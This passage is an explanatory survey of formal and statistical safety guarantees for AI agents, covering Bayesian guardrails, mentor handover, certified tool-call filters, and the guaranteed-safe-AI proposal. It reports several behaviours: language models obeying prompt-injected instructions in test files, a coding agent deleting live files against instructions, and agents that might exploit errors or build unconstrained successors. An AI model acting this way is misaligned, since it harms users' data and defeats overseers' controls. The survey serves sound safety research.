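Such a rich list also makes the α rule much harder to use. Priors over programs usually favour short ones, halving the probability for each extra bit. A true theory that takes 100 bits to describe would have a prior probability of about 10^−30, and a 95% guarantee would need an α about 20 times smaller than that. At that level the guardrail might block almost everything. The 2024 paper lists this overcaution among its open problems, because some simple theories can fit any amount of data and still treat harmless actions as harmful. Neural networks would also have to approximate the posterior, and an agent might learn to exploit their errors.

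A richer list also doesn't guarantee that the posterior finds the best theory available. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) describes an earlier result about an infinite list of theories, in which most of the posterior probability stays on bad theories for ever, although the particular bad theory keeps changing.

### Learning more slowly, or limiting the error

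Another remedy, tempered updating, gives each observation less weight by raising its probability to a power w below 1 before multiplying. With w at 0.1, 1,000 typical observations favour the 0.1% theory by only about 3 to 1. The average estimated risk is then 1.35%, and the guardrail blocks the action. But after 10,000 observations the odds are back to 43,000 to 1, so a fixed w only delays the mistake.

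*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews many such methods. Most aim to make a posterior less overconfident, and several choose w from the data. Overconfidence is a problem because the ranges computed from a misspecified model can contain the right value far less often than stated. But a wider range around the wrong rate helps only if it is wide enough to include dangerous rates. Other methods replace the probability of the data with a different measure of fit, which can change the theory that the posterior converges to. This can limit the influence of a few extreme readings, but it can't select a theory that isn't on the list.

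A proof can also allow the model to be wrong by a stated amount. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, prove that a near-optimal policy exists if the model's divergence from the truth stays below a limit for every state and action. The limit can be very strict. Suppose each step's welfare score ranges from 0 to 1, each future step counts for 90% of the one before, and the policy may fall short of the best one by 10% of the possible total. The divergence must then stay below 0.000000125. In the harm example, even the better of the two theories has a divergence more than 100,000 times this limit.

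### Handing control to a mentor

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system, when it is unsure. The agent's real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also includes theories in which rewards drop to −L, a very large loss. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying something new. If the best future reward it can expect, averaged over its theories, falls to −1 or below, the mentor takes over.

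For example, if L is 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent losses is enough to bring in the mentor, because even with the maximum reward of 1 otherwise, the average is 0.998 × 1 − 0.002 × 999 = −1. The mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn from it.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, over time, the agent does at least about as well as its best mentor and needs mentors for a shrinking share of steps. That share can shrink slowly. If future rewards lose 10% of their value per step, random handovers alone still put mentors in control of about a fifth of the steps around step one million. The proof assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list, and the performance bound gets worse as the prior probability of that environment falls.

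Their safety theorem, which does not depend on that probability, covers any event that a short computer program can recognise from the agent's history. If L is large enough for the program's length, the agent's own reward-seeking policy never causes the event before a mentor has. The proof works because the prior includes every computable environment, and therefore some in which rewards collapse as soon as the event occurs. Past data can't rule these environments out, because the event has never happened. The two-theory guardrail included no such pessimistic environments.

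This protection has major drawbacks. Each extra bit in the program doubles the L that the theorem requires, so an event that takes 100 bits to describe needs an L of about 10^30 times an unknown constant. The paper's upper limit on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L. The agent also treats good and bad novelty alike, so it may avoid a useful discovery that no mentor has made. Nobody can compute the full prior, and the paper reports no experiments with an approximation. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the safety constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

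The theorem also assumes that mentors never cause the disaster themselves, and its protection weakens each time an event recurs. If mentors have already taken an action thousands of times, the agent may take it without a handover, even if the action causes harm 1% of the time.

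## A safety filter for tool-using language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by making tool calls, which are commands to other software such as "read this file" or "send this email". The model picks a call, receives the result and picks the next one until the task is done. Some calls can't be undone, so a filter has to stop them before they run. Developers replace the model every few months, so a safety proof about one model soon goes out of date.

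Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, avoid this problem by treating the model as a controller that might do anything the filter permits. They limit the probability that any such controller causes harm during a task, so they don't have to prove anything about the model itself. The filter needs a short list of facts and a log of past calls, whereas the Bayesian guardrail needed a list of theories that included the true one.

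### From a transcript to a few facts

A session's transcript contains every prompt, call and reply, so almost no two transcripts are identical, and nobody can count how often each one leads to harm. An engineer therefore picks a few true-or-false facts that matter for safety. Baheri and Wei's main test environment is a small simulated file system with four such facts: whether the agent is in a protected directory, has permission to write, has confirmation for the change, and has already issued a destructive call. The 16 possible combinations of these facts are called abstract states.

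The agent has six types of call: read, write, delete, change permissions, send and HALT, which ends the session and hands control to a person. With 16 states, that makes 96 state-call pairs. The filter is a table of the pairs it permits, and it permits HALT in every state.

The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. The current abstract state and the call determine the probabilities of the next state. Nothing else in the transcript changes them. This is called the Markov property.
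2. Harm is permanent, so an unsafe state stays unsafe.
3. HALT ends the session safely from any state that isn't already unsafe.
4. The probabilities don't depend on which model issued the call.

An engineer can make the second assumption true by adding a fact that stays true once harm has happened. The third can fail if the agent stops halfway through a job, such as after taking money from one account but before paying it into another. The fourth is reasonable for a file system if the facts or the type of call record everything relevant, such as the file's location, because a file system handles a delete command the same way whoever sends it. It is less reasonable when the environment includes people, because a more persuasive model might more often get them to confirm a change that nobody should approve.

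The Markov property is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because a few facts have to replace the whole transcript.

### Estimating probabilities from logs

The log records which states followed each pair of a state and a call, and how often. These frequencies estimate the true probabilities, but the agent that produced the log chose its calls based on earlier results, which can bias the estimates. For example, if a call succeeds half the time and an agent repeats it until it works, every log ends with a success, and the success rate per log averages 69% rather than 50%.

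Baheri and Wei remove this bias by fixing the number of samples n for each pair before anyone looks at the log. They use the first n results and discard the rest. If a pair has fewer than n results, the calculation treats its probabilities as completely unknown. Picking n after seeing the counts brings the bias back, so for existing logs they recommend other statistical methods or a separate set of data.

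The estimate then gets an error radius:

radius = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^k − 2) · R / δ ) )

Here k is the number of possible outcomes of the call, R is the number of pairs, and 1 − δ is the confidence that the true probabilities for all pairs simultaneously lie within their radii. With 4,000 samples, 3 outcomes, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the fraction inside the logarithm is 6 × 100 / 0.05 = 12,000. Its logarithm is 9.39, so the radius is √(0.0005 × 9.39), or about 0.07. Halving the radius requires four times as many samples.

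The radius limits the sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities. Moving one percentage point from one outcome to another changes two probabilities by a point each, so a radius of 0.07 allows about 3.4 points to move.

The engineer also has to list the possible outcomes of each call, though not their probabilities. The guarantee no longer holds if an outcome is missing, but unnecessary outcomes only make the filter more cautious.

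### Working backwards from harm

The next step is to calculate the highest risk that any permitted controller could cause, starting from the end of the task as the aircraft system's optimisation did. With no calls left, the risk is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in every other. With more calls left,

worst risk now = highest average of the worst risk one call later

where "highest" covers every permitted call and every set of probabilities within the radius.

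Suppose an agent can move files, and it overwrote an important file in 1% of 4,000 logged moves. The other two outcomes, a successful move and an error message, are harmless. With the radius above, the probability of overwriting could be as high as 4.4%, which is the worst-case risk with one call left. The worst-case risk is 8.7% with two calls left (4.4% plus 95.6% of 4.4%) and 36% with ten. A safer call elsewhere in the table doesn't lower these figures, because a controller could keep choosing the dangerous one.

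If the budget for harm is 5%, the filter has to forbid moving files, even though a single move would fit within the budget. The engineer could add a fact that records whether the agent has already moved a file, and permit the call once. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this more generally with a filter that tracks the remaining budget. In this example, that filter would permit the first move, leaving about 0.6%, too little for a second. The paper proves that, for its model with uncertain probabilities, the filter admits every safe policy and no unsafe one.

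For the fixed table, Baheri and Wei prove the following theorem:

*If the four assumptions hold and every list of outcomes is complete, then with confidence 1 − δ over the logs, every controller that makes only permitted calls reaches an unsafe state within T calls with probability no higher than the computed bound.*

With the theorem's budget set to 5% and its confidence to 95%, the inequality from the first section becomes P(harm) ≤ 5% + 5% + P(assumptions fail). The second 5% is the chance that the logs were unrepresentative. If they were, every later task relies on the same faulty certificate.

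The bound also applies only to a single task. An operator who runs 100 independent tasks with a true risk of 5% each has a 99.4% chance of at least one unsafe outcome. To keep that chance below 5%, the risk per task would have to be about 0.05%. With the settings above, showing a risk that low for a call that lists harm as a possible outcome would take about 19 million samples, even if the log contained no harm. A bound this low is realistic only if the permitted calls have no listed route to harm.

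### Why the model can change

Because the calculation assumes the worst permitted controller, an operator can replace the model without recalculating. As with a barrier filter, retrying a blocked call doesn't help the agent. Filters of this kind have always worked for any controller that obeys them, so Baheri and Wei don't claim this as new. They contribute a certificate from ordinary logs, where nobody controlled which calls the agent made, whereas Hamel-De le Court and colleagues sampled each pair from a simulator.

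*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also reduces sessions to true-or-false facts and learns transition probabilities from logs, but its probabilities describe how one particular agent behaves. An operator who switches to a new language model therefore needs new logs. In exchange, the monitor can predict what the agent is likely to do and intervene early. In simulated household tasks, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but fewer tasks were completed. In the driving tests, Wang and colleagues learned each transition model from 30 recordings, far fewer than they say a formal certificate needs.

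### Choosing what to forbid

A filter that permits only HALT always meets the budget, but it stops the agent from doing anything. Baheri and Wei's procedure begins by permitting everything and forbids one pair at a time until the bound is low enough. It gives priority to pairs that a competent agent rarely uses and whose removal reduces the risk a lot, and it is designed to keep the goal reachable. Baheri and Wei don't claim the result is the least restrictive filter possible.

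The procedure uses the same logs as the certificate. This reuse can't invalidate the certificate, because the confidence statement covers the probabilities of all pairs at once and doesn't depend on the filter. If the true probabilities lie within their radii, the bound is valid for every filter. In the first section, by contrast, tuning a robot's controller on its certificate's data could invalidate the certificate.

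### A test where the true risk is known

Baheri and Wei first tested the method on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent starts in one corner, has to reach the opposite corner within 16 moves, and slips with probability 0.16. Entering the 3-by-3 block in the middle counts as harm. Without a filter, the worst controller enters it almost every time.

A filter built from 12,000 logged episodes with a risk budget of 0.10 had a certified risk of 0.072. The true worst-case risk, calculated from the grid's real probabilities, was 0.009. An adversarial controller caused harm at a rate of 0.010 across 40,000 simulated episodes, close to the exact figure, while a competent controller and a random one caused essentially none.

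The certificate was therefore eight times higher than the true risk. The excess comes from limited data, since each pair had only several hundred samples and a radius more than twice as large as in the example above. The same filter's certificate fell to 0.023 when the team recalculated it from 120,000 episodes.

Discarding surplus samples also made the filter more restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of the pairs, compared with 25.5% if it could have used every sample. So about half of the restrictions came from the discarding rule, which keeps the statistics valid, rather than from danger in the grid.

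The 95% confidence applies to repeated draws of the logs, so the team tested it by drawing 100 datasets at each of two sizes and building a new filter from each. The true risk stayed below both the certificate and the budget for every filter. At each size, 100 successes in 100 trials are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%, which supports the promised limit of 5%. The average true risk rose from 0.002 to 0.008 with the larger datasets because better estimates let the procedure permit more moves.

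### Harm that never appears in the logs

The simulated file system is closer to an agent's real work. The task is to get confirmation and then make an authorised change to production files (those in live use). An agent causes harm if it changes those files without confirmation, or if it takes a destructive step elsewhere and then sends data out. The logs came from 4,000 sessions of a scripted agent that never did either.

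Baheri and Wei built five filters from these logs, with a budget of 0.05 over 10 calls, and repeated the comparison 200 times:

| Filter | Certified risk | Risk with an adversary | Pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in: treats logged frequencies as exact | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Policy-specific: covers only the logging agent | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Count rule: forbids pairs seen fewer than 10 times | None | 0.00 | 80.2% |
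| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The plug-in filter estimated the probability of harm as zero because the logs contained no harmful events. It therefore certified the risk as zero and allowed every action, and an adversary then caused harm every time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also found that filters based on single estimates can violate their safety limits.

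The count rule was safe, but it forbade about 77 of the 96 pairs, while Baheri and Wei's filter forbade about four. The scripted agent still succeeded in 99% of sessions with each of the five filters, but the difference would matter to an agent that had another task or took a different route to the same goal.

The filter had little data, yet it permitted 92 pairs and certified a risk of 0.00. If a pair has too few samples, the calculation assumes the worst outcome on its list, so the certified risk can be this low only if forbidding about four pairs removed nearly every listed route to harm. The result of this test therefore probably depended more on the engineers' lists of outcomes than on the recorded frequencies.

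### Seven controllers behind one filter

The team then put language models behind the same filter, without refitting it. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of small open models from 2024, each at two randomness settings. These six controllers and the scripted agent each ran 150 sessions. In 39 of those, a file the agent read contained hidden instructions to do something harmful, an attack known as prompt injection. If a model proposed a forbidden call, the software blocked it and asked the model again, halting the session on the fourth block in a row.

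Without the filter, the share of sessions that ended in harm ranged from 0% to 84.7%, depending on the controller. With the filter, none of the 1,050 sessions did. At 95% confidence, the rate of harm with the filter is therefore at most 2% for each controller and at most 0.29% averaged over all seven. These results apply only to the controllers tested and to this mix of tasks and attacks, whereas the theorem covers every controller if its assumptions hold.

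The filter affected the models differently. With the less random setting and no filter, the largest model followed the hidden instructions and caused harm in 31 of 39 attacked sessions. The filter prevented harm in all of these and left the model's success rate at 55.3%. The middle-sized model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% with the filter. This model tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, but when the software blocked that call and prompted it again, it went back to get the confirmation. The smallest model had a perfect safety record because it always began with a forbidden call and halted without finishing the task.

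The team designed the environment, the four facts and the lists of outcomes to fit together, so these results provide little evidence about whether the assumptions hold elsewhere. An engineer who wraps a real company's software has to get all three right without knowing the true probabilities.

### What a missing fact costs

Baheri and Wei also prove a version of the theorem for facts that don't quite satisfy the Markov property. The engineer declares a tolerance η. Two transcripts with the same abstract state may then give different probabilities for the next state, as long as the differences add up to at most η. The calculation widens every radius by η, and over T calls this raises the bound by at most

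**T · η / 2**

The factor of one half appears because a total difference of η moves only η/2 of probability from one outcome to another, and the factor of T because this can happen at every call.

With 10 calls and an η of 0.02, the increase is up to 0.10, twice the file system's entire risk budget of 0.05. Yet at this η, the transcript's history changes the probability of any outcome by at most one percentage point. To be sure of staying within the budget, η would have to be at most 0.01 for 10 calls and 0.001 for 100 calls, even if the original bound were zero.

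The actual increase can be smaller than this. Probability can move only between listed outcomes, so if none of the permitted calls' listed outcomes can lead to harm, widening the radii causes no increase. The full increase applies when the filter has to permit calls that sometimes cause harm, as in the file-moving example.

A tolerance also cannot make up for leaving an important fact out of the abstract state. If the engineer forgets to record confirmation, the same write command in the same abstract state is harmless in one session and harmful in another. η would then have to be close to its maximum of 2, where the radius no longer excludes any probabilities.

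### A test that can refute but not certify

An engineer who declares a small η needs evidence for it. Baheri and Wei compare outcomes that followed the same state and tool call but different previous states. If the Markov property holds, the previous state should make no difference beyond chance.

They found no significant differences in any of the 160 pairs they could test on the grid, or in any of 15 pairs in the file system. They then deleted the fact recording confirmation and reran the test. This time 4 of the 7 testable pairs differed significantly, so the test detected the missing fact.

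However, the largest distance between the outcome frequencies was 0.18, far below the true effect of the missing fact on a write command. The scripted agent always waited for confirmation, so its logs contained no unconfirmed writes. The tolerance has to cover every transcript that a permitted controller could produce, including those a careful agent avoids.

The test also can't detect differences as small as the ones that matter. With all four facts in place, the largest distance in the file system was 0.08. When the team shuffled the records so that any remaining differences were due to chance, the largest distance was up to 0.20 in 95% of shuffles, so a real dependence of 0.02 could easily go unnoticed. If the engineer used 0.08 as η to be cautious, the bound would increase by up to 0.40. On the grid, the corresponding figure of 0.14 would add more than 1, making the bound useless.

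Looking further back in the transcript doesn't solve this. When Baheri and Wei compared records by both the previous state and the previous call, this split the grid's data into groups too small to test any pair. In the file system without the confirmation fact, the number of significant pairs fell from 4 to 2, though the largest measured distance rose to 0.63.

Baheri and Wei warn that a clean result isn't proof of safety, because the test can refute a set of facts but never certify one. They also warn against certifying the filter on the same logs used to add facts in response to the test. The proof holds if an engineer chooses the filter after seeing the data, but not if the engineer chooses the facts that way.

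### What lies outside the certificate

The certificate does not cover actions that bypass the filter, which require a separate proof about the software around the agent. Even when every call goes through the filter, the facts can be wrong, the lists of outcomes can be incomplete, and the environment can change.

The first two can occur together, as in a case that a software developer described on Reddit. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer asked an AI coding agent to repair software in a test copy and leave the live files alone. The test copy contained 614 folders that were links to the live files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the links and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. The account comes from a single post that has since disappeared, and the agent was not using a certified filter.

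Suppose a filter had been in place, with a fact called "inside the test copy" and a rule that permits deleting files there. Each file's path would have made the fact true, even though the file itself was stored elsewhere. The listed outcomes of the delete call would probably not have included "live files lost". The filter could then have certified a risk of zero, and no amount of log data from ordinary folders would have corrected that. An engineer who had thought of links could have fixed either the fact or the list of outcomes.

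Other facts, such as whether an email contains personal data, are uncertain because software has to judge them. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested 23 language models as judges of whether an instruction was harmful. When he calibrated them to miss at most 5% of violations, every judge had to block everything. This may be due more to the small dataset than to the judges. There were only 35 violations, and splitting them in half for calibration left fewer than the 19 that a conformal method needs for a 5% target. But strict judging also had drawbacks in Ray's tests with a running agent. One judge reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4% of sessions but stopped 78% of calls, and the agent's success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%.

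A proof can account for errors in a fact if someone can measure how often the fact is wrong. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) study the opposite situation from Baheri and Wei's, in which the effect of each action on the state is known but a neural network may misread the current state. From labelled examples, they estimate a range for the probability of each misreading. Their filter tracks every belief about the true state that fits the readings so far and permits an action only if it is safe enough under all of them. The version with a guarantee was too slow for their largest models. A faster version based on sampling could handle these models, but without the guarantee.

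Combining the two methods would require estimating both kinds of error, and the ranges for misreadings can go out of date. A camera can misread a state more often when the lighting differs from that in the labelled examples, and a judge might do the same with emails in an unfamiliar style.

Baheri and Wei's bound still holds for a new model only if the environment, interface, permissions, facts and definition of harm all stay the same. A software update might also change the environment, for example by making a "move" command overwrite existing files, which it previously did not do. If the engineer had left overwriting off the list, the certificate would no longer apply, and no one could tell this from the old logs.

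The extra widening used for history dependence also works for smaller changes. If an update shifts the probabilities for each call by a total of at most η and adds no new outcomes, widening the radii by η still covers the truth, but loosens the guarantee by up to T · η / 2. The operator would need to know η before collecting new logs, when it is usually unknown. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists two open problems for agents: how to make a guarantee weaken gradually as conditions drift instead of failing all at once, and how to compute bounds from records that aren't independent. Baheri and Wei's fixed sample sizes partly address the second problem, for environments where a few facts capture everything that matters.

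## The guaranteed safe AI proposal and proofs about agent boundaries

Baheri and Wei's certificate works in environments simple enough to describe with a few facts. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) seek similar guarantees for AI systems that drive cars, screen DNA orders or help to run critical infrastructure. Critics doubt that anyone can model such environments well enough. A newer proof avoids most of the modelling because it covers only the commands that pass through the software around an agent.

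### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier has to show that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI system plans which power stations should run tomorrow. The world model describes how electricity flows through the grid and how demand might change, and the specification is that no power line may exceed its limit. The AI proposes a schedule along with a proof that no line will overload, and the verifier accepts the schedule only if the proof is correct. The AI can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the verifier checks only the schedule and the proof. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and Dalrymple and colleagues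 note that a proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

They argue that testing alone can't provide this kind of assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, they say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. Even this overstates the evidence, since a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of passing the test. The result may also stop applying if other drivers get used to self-driving cars and start driving more aggressively around them.

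The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the grades:

| Part | Low grade | Middle grade | High grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A simulator learned from data that nobody can inspect | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully checked | Models proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Human judges rate the system | Hand-written rules for a few simple properties | Everything people might want, in every context |
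| Verifier | Improvised tests | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever | A proved limit on the probability of failure |

For a strong guarantee, the verifier must at least track how many of the possible cases it has left unchecked.

### How the world model handles uncertainty

A world model can give probabilities for random events, or combine several theories, as the Bayesian guardrail does. Neither works well for people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. For them, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest nondeterminism, where the model lists a person's possible actions without assigning them probabilities. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every action on the list. The list is a sound over-approximation if it includes everything that can really happen, even if it also includes some things that can't.

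For example, a warehouse robot might need one second to stop and travel up to 1 m while braking. The specification requires it to stop before anyone can reach it. If the model allows people to move in any direction at up to 2 m/s, a person can cover 2 m while the robot covers 1 m. The robot is therefore safe if it brakes whenever someone comes within 3 m, without any need to predict where people will walk.

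However, people can also run. If the model allows for speeds up to 6 m/s, the robot has to brake whenever someone is within 7 m, so it would hardly move in a busy warehouse. The model doesn't have to be precise, but if it covers everything people might do, the robot may be too restricted to do useful work.

Any remaining doubt about the model builds up over time, like the per-step risks in the first section. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a safety proof for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a short period, then switching it to a safe mode unless the verifier renews the approval. Short periods make the proofs easier, but 100 periods of 100 steps carry the same total risk of a model error as one run of 10,000 steps, unless somebody uses the renewals to find and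 correct errors in the model.

### A stronger claim

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also worked on the 2024 paper, had gone further a year earlier, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI" in the title of their own paper. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, their plan includes hardware with proofs based on physics, from sensors and memory chips to processors, and a way to reveal any tampering. They include hardware because attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

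In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says Tegmark and Omohundro also proposed that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used software testing tool, and says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He thinks the DNA proposal would require about a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

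The 2024 paper recommends a mix of methods, including ordinary testing, and says that proofs about small systems would be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail.

### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Critics of the proposal point out that a mathematical proof is about symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of rules for biology or human behaviour. They argue that to prove a new virus is harmless, scientists would have to simulate a human body with some 36 trillion cells, possibly over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

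Even a perfect model would need measurements to start from. A map of about one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, so a map of the whole brain at the same level of detail would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

Supporters reply that a proof of safety doesn't require a precise prediction. For example, a virus has to get into a human cell to infect someone. A verifier could compare every protein that the virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. This requires a model of a patch of cell surface about 100 nanometres in radius, rather than a whole body. The check is an over-approximation because it rejects any sequence that could enter a cell, harmful or not, so it would also block some useful sequences, such as certain gene therapies.

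Dalrymple and colleagues mention an even narrower specification, that a DNA synthesis machine provably can't make certain pathogens. If the pathogens are on a list and the software only has to recognise their sequences, the proof could be an ordinary one about software.

The narrower checks don't require simulating a body, but they guarantee less. A machine that refuses to make anything on a list could still make a new virus that isn't on it. The cell-entry check would cover new viruses, but only if scientists never wrongly rule out an interaction between two proteins. It also wouldn't cover a gene for a toxin that harms people without infecting them. Either proof would show something narrower than "safe for humans", and someone would have to argue separately that the difference doesn't matter.

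The reply about measurements works best where physics limits what can happen. The warehouse robot can rely on a limit on how fast workers run, without scanning their brains. Nobody knows of a similar limit on what a paragraph of text can persuade a reader to do. The 2024 paper uses harmful advice from a chatbot as an example of something very hard to specify, and supporters see better prospects in power grids and supply chains. The objection is therefore strong against proofs about open-ended conversation, but much weaker against proofs about machines that can cause harm in only a few well-understood ways.

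### Does the difficulty move into the world model?

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches the real world. He would rather have researchers list the dangers directly and explain why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage because other people can then challenge them. A regulator who reads that people move at up to 2 m/s can object that they sometimes run. But an assumption that the designers never noticed they were making won't be written down for anyone to challenge. The Castle Bravo team assumed in its calculations that lithium-7 would not react, and did not list this as a risk to check.

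"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also argues that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't follow, because an AI system could cause harm with a model that is accurate for only one plan, while the verifier needs a model that is good enough for every plan the system might propose.

Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for today's verification tools. That limit rules out proofs about the network itself, but this objection is easier to answer because the proposal also allows a verifier that checks only the network's outputs.

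The last safeguard is to watch for signs that the world model is wrong while the system is running. If the observations don't fit the model, a simpler backup takes over. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a backup that follows a smaller set of safety rules and assumes less about the road. A related design checks before each step that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. Proving this for one step is easier than proving that a whole journey is safe.

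A system with a guarantee still needs such a monitor because the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. The monitor must detect a failed assumption early enough for the system to respond. Suppose the robot's model assumes that workers move at no more than 2 m/s, and one runs towards it at 6 m/s. The robot has time to stop if the monitor detects this when the worker is 10 m away, but not if the worker comes round a shelf 4 m away. For a DNA machine, the first sign of a wrong model might be a sick patient, and no backup can recall a virus that has already spread.

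### What has become of the Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to a programme to develop these ideas, which Dalrymple launched and directed. According to its current director, the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs (Ammann, in the revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI*, 2026). In April 2025, nine research teams were starting work on methods for such guarantees (University of Oxford, *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*, 2025).

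ARIA then changed the plan twice. In late 2025, it cancelled a project to train specialised AI for the programme and moved the £18 million to software tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that commercial AI was improving so fast that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive without ARIA's help. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

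The reasons for the second change affect the whole proposal. ARIA says the programme had relied on the possibility that high-risk AI would not be openly available, and that this turned out to be false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. A gatekeeper's proofs cover only the outputs it checks, so they offer no protection against AI that people can use without it.

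ARIA highlights a team working on medicine supply chains that has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and begun working with companies on applications. Ammann describes open-source tools that would let many AI agents write software and prove it correct, but convincing demonstrations were still a goal in her May 2026 plan. Neither source describes a finished system with the kind of guarantee that the 2024 paper proposed, though the funded teams may have published results elsewhere. The programme ends in late 2027.

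Its next demonstrations will probably involve computer security. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall for power grids and water systems whose equipment communicates over the internet. ARIA is now offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for verified security products, and a separate team will attack those products using AI tools. The next deadline is 31 October 2026, according to the funding notice, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.

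This has a good precedent. In an earlier US military research programme, verified software, including the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a crewed helicopter. Ammann says proofs have so far become much harder as software grows, and hopes AI will change this. Success would be valuable, but it wouldn't settle the dispute about modelling the physical world, because the critics already accept that proofs can work for software.

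### A proof that covers every possible AI

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies formal proof to a much smaller target, the agentic framework. This is ordinary software that sits between a language model and the outside world and carries out the actions the model chooses. The paper proves that a framework enforces its rules whatever the model chooses.

They start from a fixed list of action types that the framework accepts, known as a typed interface. The framework they verified, PocketFlow, is a deliberately small one, and they gave it four types of action. Its policy has three rules:

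- the agent may read only files inside a chosen folder;
- it may use only tools on an approved list;
- it must stop after a set number of steps.

The proof replaces the language model with a procedure that can return any action of the right type. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested this kind of nondeterminism for modeling people, and here it is applied to the AI. It is practical here because the interface limits what the AI can request, whereas nothing similar limits what people can do in a warehouse.

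Suppose the limit is 20 steps and the counter starts at 0. Whenever the counter is below 20, the framework may carry out one more action and add 1, so the counter is still at most 20. Once it reaches 20, the framework refuses further actions. The counter can therefore never exceed 20, whichever actions the AI picks. A tester would have to try about 1.1 trillion sequences to cover every combination of 20 actions, even without counting different file names.

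The full proof uses two models of the framework, a simple one that contains the safety rules and a detailed one that follows how the code handles each action. It has to show that:

1. the two models start in matching states;
2. for every step of the detailed model, the simple model has a matching step in response to the same action;
3. if the simple model's step obeys the policy, so does the detailed model's.

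A separate proof shows that the simple model obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. Together, these results give the theorem:

*Whatever sequence of typed actions the AI produces, every event that the detailed model emits obeys the policy.*

This theorem needs no logs and contains no probabilities, unlike Baheri and Wei's certificate, but it does not establish whether a permitted action is harmful. An agent could send a false statement through an approved email tool without breaking any rule. If the approved tools include one that runs any command, the theorem shows little more than that the agent used that tool. Moon and Varshney accept both points and say that the guarantee's strength depends on how narrow the interface is.

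### Who checks the specification?

Writing such proofs by hand takes specialists a long time. Moon and Varshney had two of Anthropic's Claude models write the specification, the proof and the models of the framework. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, then checked the result and translated the verified program into Python. Checking each part took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds.

Dafny can reject a faulty proof, but it can't check whether the specification matches what people want. The AI that writes the safety property doesn't see the framework's code, because it might otherwise just describe what the code already does and call that safe. The specification must also be valid Dafny, and the proof must fail both after the software removes most of the proof's content and after an AI inserts a plausible mistake. If a damaged proof still passes, the specification is too weak.

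The team tried the method on two agents, one that reads files and one that looks up documents to answer questions. They ran it on each agent twice, once with the code hidden and once with it visible. All four runs passed every test, and Dafny accepted all the final proofs.

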